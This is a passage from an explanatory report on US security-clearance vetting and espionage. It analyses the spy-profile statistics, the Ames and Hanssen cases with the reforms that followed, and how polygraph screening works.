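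Jeffrey Carney's case shows how visible such a crisis can be. In 1983 Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin with access to highly sensitive intelligence, was in distress after realizing that he was gay, which he did not dare to reveal in the service. He told his supervisors that he no longer wanted the job and that they should take away his clearance. He would have been hard to replace, so they recommended psychiatric counseling instead. He began crossing into East Berlin, where intelligence officers deliberately befriended him, and he gave them secrets for the next six years.

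Carney's case is not enough to show that crises predict espionage. The PERSEREC list of crises includes engagements, new relationships and house moves as well as deaths and divorces, and Herbig and Wiskoff themselves point out that most people have ups and downs in any period of eight months. If a third of all cleared employees have an event on the list in such a period, the spies were no more likely to have had one than their colleagues.

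### The missing comparison group

Nearly every figure in the four reports describes only spies, and the 80 percent figure has no clear meaning without a comparable rate for loyal staff.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people hold clearances, ten of them are spies, and eight of the ten show some warning sign. The value of the sign then depends on how many loyal people also show it.

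| Loyal staff who show the sign | Loyal people flagged | Spies flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | about 800,000 | 8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 40 percent | about 400,000 | 8 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 8 percent | about 80,000 | 8 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 percent | about 10,000 | 8 | about 1 in 1,250 |

In the first row, the sign is worthless because a flagged person is no more likely to be a spy than someone picked at random. In the second row, where 80 percent of spies and 40 percent of other staff show the sign, it doubles the odds, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000. Under Bayes' theorem, the odds that a flagged person is a spy equal the odds before anyone looked for the sign, multiplied by the share of spies who show it and divided by the share of other staff who show it. If other staff showed the sign more often than spies, a person who showed it would be less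 likely to be a spy.

The 80 percent figure is also weak because it counts anyone with at least one item from a long list. As the list gets longer, the share of loyal people with something on it rises too. If eight problems each affected 10 percent of loyal staff, independently of one another, 57 percent of loyal staff would have at least one. With 80 percent of spies having at least one, having one would raise the odds that a person is a spy by a factor of only 1.4.

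Sex is the one trait for which numbers are available to compare spies with people who have access to secrets, and the comparison makes men's overrepresentation look smaller. Men made up 91 percent of the people who began to spy from 1990 on, but Herbig notes that four times as many men as women hold government and military jobs with access to secrets. If men are 80 percent of those with the opportunity to spy, their share of spies is about 1.14 times their share of that group. This is a rough estimate, since many recent spies had no clearance and no such job.

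Herbig and Wiskoff made one comparison of this kind themselves. Naturalized citizens were 17 percent of the spies in their report but only 3.8 percent of the US population in 2000, a ratio of more than four to one. The right comparison is with naturalized citizens' share of the people who had access to secrets over the whole half-century, which the report does not give. Foreign services also seem to single out naturalized citizens, since they had recruited 46 percent of the naturalized spies, against 17 percent of those born in the United States. The ratio may reflect whom those services approach as much as who is willing to spy.

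Comparing known spies with loyal staff would still leave out the spies nobody has caught. Wood and Wiskoff found in 1992 that spies stopped at their first attempt were mostly young and either single or divorced. Many were junior enlisted men who had volunteered for the money. Those who passed information were better educated, usually married and more often civilians. If spies caught at once differ this much from those who get further, those never caught may differ from both groups. Heavy drinking and wild spending may be common in the files partly because they help expose spies.

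Other researchers have looked for a typical spy without finding one. For a 1988 Air Force report, which Wood and Wiskoff reviewed, Crawford studied 23 Air Force personnel who had spied or tried to, and found no fixed characteristics that could form a profile. He suspected that many had taken an opportunity and were otherwise much like their colleagues, but case histories of spies alone cannot show whether spies resemble other people. Between 1983 and 1998, a government project called Slammer interviewed convicted spies, often in prison, and gave many of them psychological tests. The interviewers asked different people different questions and never defined their terms rigorously, so the results were of little use and the project was suspended.

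In 2008 Herbig repeated her and Wiskoff's earlier conclusion that the guidelines do not usefully "read backwards" to predict who will become a spy. She still thought them useful for filtering out applicants with poor judgment, but that is a claim about reliability, which cannot be tested with the files on spies.

### People who passed the checks while spying

The individual cases are better evidence than the totals of what a check missed when there was something to find. Herbig and Wiskoff list at least six people who gained or kept a clearance while spying. The list includes David Boone, although his reinvestigation ended his access. The other five passed their checks.

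James Clark had been spying with a small ring for about ten years when he applied for a clearance as a government contractor in 1986. He lied on the application about roughly twenty years of involvement in radical and Communist groups, and received a Secret clearance. He later became a civilian analyst for the Army, which renewed the clearance in 1992. Theresa Squillacote, a government lawyer in the same ring, and Glenn Souther, who was not in the ring, also obtained their clearances while spying.

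Background investigations are meant to uncover a past like Clark's, and people who had known him for years could presumably have described it. But agencies reserved the fuller investigations, with personal interviews, for Top Secret and above. To catch someone like Clark, an agency could extend those interviews to Secret clearances. Herbig and Wiskoff thought that too expensive and proposed better checks of finances and criminal records instead, but those checks would not have exposed his politics.

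The two reinvestigations that James Hall passed are harder to excuse. Hall, an Army warrant officer, lived lavishly during the seven years he spied and told conflicting stories about where the money came from. The Army also renewed the clearance of Clyde Conrad, who eventually made more than a million dollars from spying. He ran a ring of American soldiers in West Germany that sold NATO's defense plans. One of his recruits, Roderick Ramsay, had robbed a bank in Vermont the year he joined the Army but still obtained a clearance.

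More persistent questions about money might have stopped Hall and Conrad, but they would have been less useful against most of the others. The amount paid is known for 172 of the people in the 2017 report. Of these, 94 received nothing, usually because the authorities intercepted them before they were paid or because they spied out of conviction. Acquaintances or other sources reported unexplained wealth in 44 of the 209 cases.

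Ana Montes took no interest in getting rich. In 1984, as a graduate student in Washington, she befriended Marta Velazquez, a fellow student whom Cuban intelligence had recruited the year before. Velazquez recruited her in turn, and in March 1985 the two traveled secretly to Cuba for training. Montes then found a job at the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she rose to be its top analyst on Cuba while reporting to Havana for 16 or 17 years. The FBI arrested her in September 2001. (Herbig and Wiskoff left her out of their 2002 figures because no court had sentenced her yet. They did the same with Brian Regan, another recently arrested suspect.)

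Montes was disloyal before she applied, but her entry check did not detect it. Colleagues later noticed her scorn for American policy toward Cuba and other left-wing governments in Latin America. According to Herbig, security officials looked into the repeated concerns and decided in her favor each time. These decisions were difficult because many loyal analysts dislike the policies they work on. An agency that removed them all would lose much of its expertise, and nobody has measured how well such dislike predicts espionage.

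Her case also qualifies the claim that hardly anyone seeks a clearance in order to spy. Velazquez went on to work as a lawyer for several US agencies. Kendall Myers, Gwendolyn's husband, agreed to work for Cuba and then, on its instructions, looked for a government job with access to secrets. Clark, Squillacote and Souther were spying before they received their clearances. Edward Buchanan admitted that he had joined the Air Force planning to sell secrets, and the Moynihan Commission named two more such cases, Karl Koecher and Larry Wu-tai Chin. With Montes, that makes at least nine of the 209, or about 4 percent. The share is small, but Montes, Myers and Velazquez, who all worked for Cuba, were among the longest-serving spies in the files. An agency that expects to face a foreign intelligence service willing to wait years for results has more reason to invest in vetting applicants than the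 overall average suggests.

### When a check adds to the danger

Even a check that correctly finds a problem can do harm. Investigators revoked Boone's access because of his debts, without knowing he was a spy. This stopped him from getting new secrets, but he still knew the ones he had already learned.

Before Thomas Cavanagh began to spy, he feared that he would lose his clearance at his next reinvestigation and, with it, the income he needed to pay his debts. The FBI intercepted his offer to the Soviets, and he received two life sentences. The reinvestigation might well have exposed his debts, but because he knew roughly when it would come, he had time to turn to espionage in desperation.

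Others turned to espionage after an agency acted against them. The CIA was preparing Edward Lee Howard for a post in Moscow but dismissed him after a polygraph test revealed his drug use and heavy drinking. He took revenge by selling what he knew, and in 1985 he escaped FBI surveillance and defected to the Soviet Union. Brian Orr, a civilian computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory, lost his access in 2011 and retired, taking technical data on the network that controls military satellites. He sold it for $5,000 to an FBI agent posing as a Chinese representative.

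These four cases cannot show how often vetting provokes espionage. Agencies deny or revoke thousands of clearances a year, and almost none of the people affected go on to spy. The cases do show that removing an employee carries a risk that refusing an applicant does not, because the employee remembers secrets and may hold a grievance. Of the 62 people who spied without a clearance, ten relied on what they remembered. An agency that removes someone for debt or drinking therefore has a security reason to help that person find another job and deal with unpaid bills.

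### A study that could settle more of it

Medical researchers who study a rare disease often use a case-control design, in which they compare people who have the disease with similar people who do not. The same design would provide the missing comparison for espionage if an agency opened its own files.

Researchers would start with the 138 people who held a clearance when they began to spy. For each spy, they would randomly pick, say, ten other employees who had the same kind of job at the same agency and clearance level in the same year. They would pull everyone's original background investigation and last check before the matched spy began spying. Someone else would remove names and any hints of a later arrest. Readers who did not know which files belonged to spies would then use a single set of rules to record debts, drinking, foreign ties, lies and crises. This would remove the biggest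 bias in the PERSEREC data, because no one's file would reflect the extra scrutiny that follows an arrest. Comparing the two files would show whether any difference between spies and other employees existed at entry or developed later.

A study of this size could measure common signs much more reliably than rare ones. If 80 percent of the spies and 40 percent of the others showed a sign, it would appear in about 110 of the 138 spies and 552 of the 1,380 others, a difference too large to attribute to chance. If 7 percent of the spies and 3.5 percent of the others had a criminal record, that would be about 10 spies and 48 others, a gap that chance could plausibly produce. The 1,380 might include a few undiscovered spies, but at anything like the known base rate there would be too few to affect the results.

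Old files may be thin or missing, and outsiders could not check work that used classified records. Still, PERSEREC has done similar work before. Herbig's 2008 PERSEREC report had a companion, classified Secret, for which Lynn Fischer and John Leather reviewed classified sources on espionage cases from 1985 to 2005. They wanted to learn whether these sources added anything to the public ones, and Herbig's report describes the effort as successful. Adding the files of loyal employees to such a project would require more reading but no new kind of access.

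Even a perfect version would leave out the applicants whom agencies refused. To learn about them, researchers could compare borderline applicants who happened to get a lenient adjudicator with those who happened to get a strict one. That might show whether the people cleared by lenient adjudicators later broke more security rules, but it probably wouldn't reveal much about espionage. If 1 in 100,000 cleared people spied, and 50,000 borderline applicants who were cleared were each ten times as likely to do so, researchers could expect about five spies among them.

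## How Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen kept their clearances

Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, two of the most damaging American spies, sold secrets to Moscow for years while working on operations against Soviet and Russian intelligence. After their arrests, congressional staff and government inspectors read their records, interviewed hundreds of people and questioned both men. Although the files of loyal employees remain closed, the resulting reports show what security staff knew about Ames and Hanssen at each check and what they did about it.

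### Ames before he spied

Ames joined the CIA full time in 1962, at 20, as a clerk. In his entry polygraph that March he admitted that he and a friend had drunkenly "borrowed" a liquor store's delivery bicycle, and that the police had let them go with a reprimand. He passed. The background investigation, completed in May, found nothing negative in police or credit records, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994). Yet police in Washington had arrested him for drunkenness in April. Either the investigator searched the police records too early or the search missed the arrest. Finding it would hardly have identified him as a spy, since he did not start spying until 23 years later.

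In 1967 the CIA gave Ames a psychological assessment before training him to recruit and run foreign agents. It measured his fitness for the job, not his loyalty. He scored low on the qualities the work required and came across as a loner. The results predicted his career fairly well, since he was good at handling paperwork and established sources but poor at finding new ones.

Evidence that Ames was unreliable built up in the 1970s, but the managers who chose his assignments saw little of it. At a Christmas party in 1973 he got so drunk that staff from the Office of Security, which ran the CIA's vetting, had to help him home. The following Christmas a security officer found him drunk and in a compromising position with a female colleague. The office recorded each incident in an "eyes only" memorandum in his security file, and his supervisors apparently never learned of either. In 1976 he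 left a briefcase on the New York subway containing papers that could have exposed a Soviet source. He seems to have received only a verbal reprimand.

Ames's drinking got worse in Mexico City, where he worked from 1981 to 1983. After one traffic accident he was too drunk to answer the police or recognize the embassy officer who came to help him. A supervisor asked headquarters to assess him for alcohol abuse after Ames argued loudly with a Cuban official at a reception. The assessment consisted of one counseling session and some blood tests, which were normal. Ames denied having a problem, and the medical office did not ask the Office of Security or his own managers what they knew.

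The Office of Security routinely reinvestigated Ames's background in February 1983. Its report described a social drinker who became "a bit enthusiastic" when he overindulged, and identified no serious alcohol problem. The investigators could have questioned that description without new evidence, because their own office had already written two memoranda about his drinking.

Ames was also hiding a relationship with Maria del Rosario Casas Dupuy, the cultural attaché at the Colombian embassy in Mexico City and a paid CIA source. The CIA banned sexual relationships with recruited sources and required its officers to report close relationships with foreigners. Some of his colleagues knew about her, but Ames filed no report while in Mexico and nobody made him.

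In September 1983 the CIA put Ames in charge of a counterintelligence branch that examined its Soviet operations for signs of betrayal. The post gave him access to CIA operations involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. His new managers knew nothing about his drinking in Mexico.

When Ames announced in April 1984 that he planned to marry Rosario, the CIA vetted her too. She passed a polygraph, and investigators interviewed five of her friends and associates. Some said she came from a rich and prominent family, but nobody checked this in Colombia. The counterintelligence staff still recommended moving Ames to a less sensitive job because he was marrying a foreigner. The head of the Directorate of Operations, the CIA's clandestine branch, accepted the recommendation, but Ames stayed in the same job.

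Following the staff's recommendation was probably the CIA's best chance to limit the harm Ames would do. The staff made it no later than February 1985, two months before he first approached the Soviets, and his managers could have followed it without suspecting him of anything. Ames would still have remembered some of what he had read, but he would have lost his easy access to the files.

### How Ames passed as a working spy

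Ames's divorce left him with a $12,600 settlement to pay and more than $33,000 in credit card and other debts. On April 16, 1985, he left an envelope at the Soviet embassy in Washington for the senior KGB officer and asked for $50,000. The visit looked normal because he had permission to meet Soviet diplomats as possible recruits. The KGB paid in May. On June 13, unprompted, he handed over documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. The Soviets executed at least ten of the people he betrayed.

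Ames did his worst damage within two months of his first visit to the Soviet embassy, so even a perfect check a year later would not have prevented it.

The CIA was supposed to repeat the polygraph every five years, but by 1986 it had not tested Ames for almost a decade. At a test on May 2, 1986, he reacted strongly when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever "pitched" him, meaning asked him to work for it. He attributed his reaction to having helped pitch Soviet officials himself, to the possibility that a recent defector had told the Soviets about him, and to worry that someone would approach him in Rome, his next post. The examiner repeated the questions, described Ames as "bright [and] direct" and judged him truthful. The examiner's supervisors agreed.

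FBI staff who reread the charts in June 1993 concluded that the CIA had never resolved this reaction. They also saw signs of deception in Ames's responses to questions about disclosing classified material. By then the FBI was investigating him for espionage, which may have influenced their reading.

Polygraph examiners routinely ask about a strong reaction, and the question often leads to an admission. Ames instead used it to talk the examiner out of any suspicion, and his job gave him believable reasons to be nervous about Soviet recruiters.

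One of Ames's supervisors in Rome later recalled that Ames was drunk about three times a week. Colleagues knew that he spent lavishly. The security officer there raised both problems with the senior CIA officer, but people believed that his wife Rosario's family was rich, and nothing went into Ames's file. A subordinate who suspected that Ames was not reporting all his meetings with a Soviet official searched the office database and concluded that she was right, but she told no senior manager.

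Ames returned to Washington in July 1989 and within two weeks bought a house in Arlington, Virginia, for $540,000 in cash. He earned less than $70,000 a year. That November a colleague told the CIA's Counterintelligence Center that he was living beyond his means. The colleague knew that the family of Ames's wife, Rosario, was not wealthy and that Ames had known about the Soviet sources lost in 1985 and 1986.

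The investigator who took up the lead found no record of a mortgage, and in January 1990 the Treasury Department sent him details of three large cash transactions. Ames had deposited $13,000 in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986, and had exchanged Italian lire for about $22,000 on his return from Rome. The investigator then left for a two-month training course. Nobody took over the inquiry, and when he came back his managers gave him other leads.

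In the fall of 1990 the investigators decided Ames needed a reinvestigation and a polygraph, but they waited for his next routine test, due in 1991, to avoid alerting him. A memo to the Office of Security that December described the cash, the house and a Jaguar worth about $49,000, and suggested innocent explanations such as an insurance payment after his mother's death. Security staff checked his credit union and found that he had borrowed $25,000 toward the car, which made the purchase look less suspicious. They asked no other bank for records, and officials later said they had not known the law allowed it.

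The background investigation that followed was thorough. Colleagues reported that Ames left his safe open, spent more than his salary could explain and had paid cash for his house. One said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, but took it back because Ames did not fit the profile. The security officer who assessed these results decided they had no counterintelligence implications.

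The results reached the Office of Security on April 12, 1991, the day of Ames's polygraph, but the examiners did not see them. They asked him only the standard question about money, whether he was concealing any financial difficulties. He said no and showed no reaction. His answer may well have been true, since the KGB had paid him more than $1.8 million by then.

Ames reacted when the polygraph examiner asked whether he was concealing contacts with foreigners. After several hours the examiner stopped the test and told him to come back. He passed four days later with a different examiner. The first examiner wrote in the file that he was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation". Ames had expected hard questions about the house and had prepared a notarized letter that presented it as a gift from his mother-in-law, but nobody asked him about it.

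The polygraph result made the investigators less suspicious. In July a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that Rosario's family was prominent and financially stable, and in the fall the investigators put the inquiry on hold. Ames said that passing the 1986 test had also made him more confident and less anxious. A polygraph that misses a spy can therefore leave an agency worse off than if it had not tested him.

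A joint CIA and FBI team, formed in 1991, listed 198 CIA employees who had known about the lost cases and picked out 29, including Ames, for closer attention. The team resumed the financial inquiry in the spring of 1992, and by August it had matched his deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

Investigators could have made that match much sooner. The records were available by 1987 and 1988, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997), but neither agency asked for them until the summer of 1992. In a separate review, the CIA Inspector General estimated that understaffing the financial inquiry had by itself delayed Ames's identification by at least two years.

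### The few checks on Hanssen

Hanssen, a certified public accountant with a master's degree in business, joined the FBI in January 1976 after four years in the Chicago police. His background investigation and interviews gave no sign that he was likely to spy, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003). He was insecure and had been fascinated by espionage since childhood, but neither trait came out when he applied. Many loyal applicants are presumably interested in espionage too.

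The reviewers thought the flaws Hanssen brought to the FBI probably mattered more than anything that happened to him there. His case therefore only partly fits the view that employees become less trustworthy over time. He does not seem to have joined in order to spy, but he changed less than that view implies.

In November 1979 Hanssen volunteered to spy for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. He stopped in 1981 after his wife found him reading one of its messages in their basement. From 1985 to 1991 he spied for the KGB, which paid him at least $500,000 in cash, and he spied for Russia again from 1999 until his arrest in 2001. He exposed dozens of human sources, including two KGB officers whom Ames had betrayed a few months earlier.

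In 25 years the FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph or asked him to complete a detailed financial disclosure form. It reinvestigated him once, in 1996, when a five-year cycle would have produced four reinvestigations by then. The principal investigators did not have his personnel file, security file or credit reports. They spoke mainly to references he had supplied, never interviewed him, and were not required to analyze what they collected.

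The FBI later conceded that this reinvestigation had produced unresolved warning signs about Hanssen's finances and his contacts with a Russian defector, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007). TIME reported that a family friend had told a background investigator that the Hanssens might have inherited money. As in Ames's case, nobody checked this guess about family wealth.

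Hanssen showed few of the personal problems common in the files on known spies. He did not drink heavily, use drugs or gamble. His colleagues saw a devout Catholic with six children and strong anti-Communist views. He did not flaunt money at work, though he bought a stripper a Mercedes and jewels.

But Hanssen was plainly careless with secrets. In the late 1980s he disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was debriefing. His colleagues tried informally to limit what he saw, and someone told a supervisor, who took no formal action. In the early 1990s he broke into the computer files of colleagues and superiors, then reported it himself as a demonstration of weak security. Later he tried to install password-breaking software on his FBI computer and said he wanted to connect a color printer.

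The inspectors thought the breaches showed he was unfit to handle sensitive information, though they did not necessarily point to espionage. None of the incidents appeared in his personnel or security file. Today's adjudicative guidelines treat mishandling protected information as a concern in its own right, but adjudicators can only weigh recorded incidents.

The FBI also ignored a warning from Hanssen's brother-in-law, who was himself an FBI agent. In 1990 he heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a dresser drawer. He reported this and other suspicious incidents to a supervisor in Chicago, who dismissed them. No FBI rule required the supervisor to pass the report on.

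From 1995 Hanssen worked at the State Department, where for six years nobody supervised him or evaluated his performance. He used a computer connected to the FBI's case system to search for his own name, his address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. The system could log such searches, but the FBI reviewed the logs only after someone made an allegation.

### Innocent people who looked guilty

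After Ames's arrest, the FBI was still looking for a Russian spy who had reportedly done even more damage. It decided early on that the spy worked for the CIA and settled on one CIA officer as its main suspect. The Justice Department's Inspector General considered the initial choice understandable. But a long investigation produced no conclusive evidence against the officer, and the investigators became convinced of his guilt anyway, partly because he sometimes behaved suspiciously and partly because they believed they had picked him by an objective, scientific process.

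The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented the officer as a major spy and asked whether it could prosecute him. Several senior FBI managers doubted that he was the right man, but the report omitted their doubts. The department brought no charges, and the FBI later cleared him. During this search, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees.

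Hanssen found the investigation in the case system in 1999 and learned the officer's name within a day. He told interviewers that he decided to warn the Russians in order to "save" the suspect. The FBI identified Hanssen in late 2000 from information it received about a Russian spy, and no vetting check contributed to the identification.

The search for Ames had also harmed an innocent person. In 1988 the CIA investigated an employee who had known about some of the lost cases, had trouble passing polygraphs and was spending far more than a CIA salary. The money came from a spouse's inheritance, but the CIA still took away the employee's access to sensitive operations. The inquiry lasted a year and occupied the only investigator assigned to the lost cases, who later looked into Ames. He may have found Ames's story easier to believe because he had just seen an inheritance explain another employee's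 suspicious wealth.

In another inquiry, the same investigator reviewed 90 people in a CIA office that the KGB might have penetrated. He identified ten suspects but reported that there were "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out. One would expect this result if warning signs are common among loyal staff.

### Did the method fail, or did nobody apply it?

Ames had spied for almost nine years, so the CIA could hardly claim that its screening had worked. But the CIA Inspector General found it difficult to conclude that the screening techniques themselves were inadequate, and leaned toward the view that they were poorly applied. The Inspector General traced the main failing to offices that did not share what they knew. The failures in the Ames and Hanssen cases partly support that judgment.

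| What went wrong | Case | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Entry checks gave no sign of future spying | Both | Method: there was little to find |
| The 1983 investigation found no serious drinking problem | Ames | Application: the Office of Security had reports of it |
| Managers did not carry out the decision to move him | Ames | Application |
| He explained away a strong polygraph reaction in 1986 | Ames | Both |
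| The 1991 examiners did not see the background investigation | Ames | Application |
| He passed the repeat test in 1991 | Ames | Both |
| The financial inquiry stalled | Ames | Application |
| He had few of the usual personal problems | Hanssen | Method |
| He faced no polygraph, no financial disclosure and one weak reinvestigation | Hanssen | Application |
| Supervisors did not record breaches or a relative's warning | Hanssen | Application |

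Most of the failures happened because the vetting method was not properly applied. Ames's two polygraphs are the hardest to classify. The retesting program was behind schedule, and many examiners felt that managers cared more about finishing tests than about doing them well. Examiners told the CIA Inspector General's team that the method was not at fault, because Ames's examiners had been too friendly to make him fear detection. But defenders of the polygraph could explain away almost any miss this way. General research on the polygraph's accuracy is better evidence than two tests of one man.

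Ames's drinking shows why applying vetting standards better would still not have made them a way to identify spies. The CIA Inspector General concluded that alcohol abuse does not predict espionage, because so many people drink too much and so few spy. Several managers said that others in the Directorate of Operations had much worse problems. The CIA could still have judged Ames too unreliable to be put in charge of protecting its most sensitive sources, because he had lost classified papers and got too drunk to speak to the police.

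The two explanations also overlap, because agencies sometimes did not apply the method for fear of its errors. After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's National Security Division proposed random polygraphs. The FBI's most senior officials refused, largely because they worried about false positives. The CIA was cautious because James Angleton, who ran its counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, had suspected so many colleagues that the agency fired some officers without adequate justification. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the reaction against him had weakened counterintelligence for years.

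Some of the neglect was harder to excuse. The Senate committee wrote that an officer who had passed training, a polygraph and an overseas posting became a "member of the club" whose fitness nobody questioned. A commission led by William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, found that FBI agents saw security work as bureaucratic and a threat to their careers, according to Government Executive's *FBI valued career advancement over security, report says* (2002).

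Both spies said that stricter checks might have deterred them. Ames said he might not have started if he had known that he would face a polygraph the next year. Hanssen told interviewers that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, and he considered financial disclosure the strongest deterrent. These statements are weak evidence because both men made them after their arrest, when they had reason to blame the system. Ames also kept spying after he learned about the 1986 polygraph.

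### What a properly run system could have caught

Vetting at entry probably would not have stopped either Ames or Hanssen. By early 1985, before Ames betrayed anyone, vetting could have reduced his access, but only because of his drinking, security lapses and marriage, and it could not have shown that he was about to spy.

An examiner and a colleague might have exposed Ames in May 1986, after about a year of spying, if the examiner had pressed him about his reaction and the colleague had looked at his bank deposits. By then he had betrayed the CIA's most important Soviet sources, but an arrest would still have prevented nearly eight more years of spying. If the agencies had examined everyone with access in 1987 or 1988, the deposits would have pointed to Ames. About 40 CIA employees had known about all the lost cases, so searching among them would have been far more manageable than testing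 the entire staff. From November 1989 the CIA also had the colleague's tip, and any determined inquiry should have found the rest of the money.

A reinvestigation of Hanssen in 1981 might have found little, because the GRU had paid him only about $21,000, and he said he had made several $1,000 donations to charity after his wife caught him. A reinvestigation in the late 1980s would have had a much better chance, because he put large amounts of KGB cash into a savings account under his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. But he could have left the account off a disclosure form, so the FBI would have needed the bank's records.

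Hanssen's disclosures to a defector in the late 1980s gave the FBI grounds to take him off Soviet work, and his brother-in-law's report in 1990 should have led to an inquiry into his money. From 1995, a routine review of computer logs could have revealed that he was searching for his own name. The 1996 reinvestigation came during an eight-year break in his spying, so investigators would have had to look for old deposits and unexplained spending. Nobody can know how he would have done on a polygraph, and Ames passed two while spying.

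### What the CIA and FBI changed

In 1994 Congress required the CIA to coordinate counterintelligence with the FBI. It also gave investigators new authority to obtain the financial and travel records of employees with access to classified information. The new authority addressed one of the main obstacles in the Ames inquiry, although the Office of Security had been unaware of powers it already had.

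The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended that the CIA record misconduct officially, limit the access of people under suspicion, search staff at random as they left and prevent them from copying secrets to disks. The CIA had tried exit searches in the late 1970s but dropped them because they were inconvenient, and Ames later carried documents out in shopping bags. The CIA Inspector General recommended holding 23 current and former officials accountable. CIA director James Woolsey reprimanded 11, seven of whom had already retired, and did not fire or demote anyone. The Senate committee called his response seriously inadequate.

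The FBI assigned many more people to espionage cases after the Ames case but left its own staff largely unchecked until it arrested Hanssen. Fox News, citing the Webster commission's findings, reported that even in 2002 the FBI was not complying with a presidential order that agents with access to the most sensitive secrets disclose their finances. After Hanssen's arrest, the FBI created a Security Division, a unit to look for spies among its own employees, and a program for recording security incidents. Between 2001 and 2005, the number of people subject to periodic and random polygraphs rose from 550 to 18,384.

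In 2007 the Justice Department's Inspector General checked the FBI's progress on 21 earlier recommendations and found much of the work unfinished. The FBI still had no fully working central store of worrying information about employees, and security staff could often choose whether to tell the spy-hunting unit about a problem. In most reinvestigations the FBI had stopped interviewing references and neighbors. It now interviewed the employee, but the interviewer prepared using only the employee's own questionnaire. The case system that Hanssen had exploited was more secure, but authorized users could still misuse it. The FBI had abandoned a planned replacement for the system in 2005.

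Leandro Aragoncillo's case tested these reforms. The FBI hired him as an intelligence analyst in 2004. His credit report showed large debts and a recent substantial payment to a creditor, but the reviewer wrote that it contained "no pertinent information". He passed a polygraph. He later received access to especially restricted intelligence, for which he was ineligible because two of his siblings were not US citizens.

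In November 2004 a colleague saw the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted in a search on his screen. She knew that his group worked on terrorism and that he had just visited family in the Philippines, and she told the security officer the same day. She explained that everyone had become more careful since the Hanssen case. The security officer doubted that a spy would work at a screen others could see, and did not check the computer logs.

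Four months later, immigration officials asked about Aragoncillo's involvement in an associate's case. The FBI treated this as possible misconduct, not a security matter. It did not check the logs until July 2005, and its counterintelligence unit took up the case the day the results came in. Prosecutors charged Aragoncillo that September with passing documents to current and former Philippine officials, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. The charges came ten months after the colleague's warning, while Ames was arrested more than four years after a colleague warned the CIA about his money.

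## How well polygraph screening finds spies

The spy Aldrich Ames passed the polygraph twice. To measure how often spies pass, researchers need studies in which they know who lied, but agencies adopted the test widely without many such studies. In July 2006, 24 federal agencies had polygraph programs and employed about 600 examiners, according to the Justice Department inspector general's report *Use of Polygraph Examinations in the Department of Justice*. The polygraph center at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency now oversees the quality of testing at more than 30 partner agencies.

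### What the instrument records

A polygraph uses a band around the chest, a cuff on the arm and electrodes on the fingers to record breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers yes-or-no questions. Bassett, who volunteered as a practice subject for student examiners, described feeling a heartbeat through the arm from the pressure of the cuff (*DCSA polygraph, a step closer to a more trusted workforce*, 2025). One run covers 10 to 12 questions in about five minutes (Heo and Hwang, *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm*, 2025).

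The examiner infers lies by comparing the reactions the instrument records to different questions, usually with a method called the comparison question technique. In an inquiry about a stolen ring, a "relevant" question might be whether the person took the ring, and a "comparison" question might be whether he has ever taken anything that wasn't his. The method assumes that the thief will react more strongly to the relevant question, while an innocent person will react at least as strongly to the comparison question. In one common scoring method, the examiner gives a relevant question a plus if the reaction to the comparison question was larger, a minus if it was smaller and a zero otherwise, then adds up the scores and counts a low enough total as deception.

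People can have all of the reactions a polygraph measures for reasons other than lying. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the fear of being judged deceptive affects these reactions, and truthful people can feel that fear too. Anxiety about the test can also affect them. The council also found evidence that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others already think them guilty. An honest analyst whose office mate has just been arrested for spying might react sharply to any question about foreign agents. Because the ambiguity lies in the body's responses, the council expected better equipment and better chart reading to bring only modest gains.

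### Questions about an incident and questions about a career

A question about a specific event, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?", has a clear answer that the person knows. Screening doesn't investigate a particular event, so the examiner has to ask something broader, like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An honest engineer with twenty years of service may remember a remark to her husband, or a meeting at which one person's clearance had lapsed. If she answers no, she may feel that she is lying, although the examiner has no interest in either episode. The National Research Council saw no sign that any agency had a clear and stable standard for what counts as a truthful answer to such questions.

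General questions also weaken the comparison used to score the test. A screening question about past contacts with foreigners is almost as broad as the comparison question beside it, so the reactions of liars and truthful people probably differ less than they would in a theft inquiry. Screening job applicants also requires predicting what they will do. An examiner may correctly conclude that an applicant lied about using marijuana, but nobody has shown that such a lie predicts espionage.

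The concealed information test avoids some of these problems but is of little use for screening. The examiner shows the suspect several items, only one of which figured in the crime. Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, give the example of a stolen gold ring shown among earrings, a necklace, a brooch and a bracelet. The thief recognizes the ring and reacts to it, while an innocent person has no reason to single it out. The examiner must therefore know details of the crime that only the culprit would recognize, and an agency that screens its whole staff for unknown spies has no such details.

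### The National Research Council's review

The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the US nuclear weapons laboratories, commissioned the council's review after intelligence suggested in 1998 that China had stolen weapons secrets from the laboratories. The department began its first polygraph screening program in March 1999 with about 800 people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, and that fall Congress expanded the program to 13,000. Scientists at the laboratories objected that the test had little scientific support. In 2001 Congress told the department to redesign the program and take account of whatever the council found.

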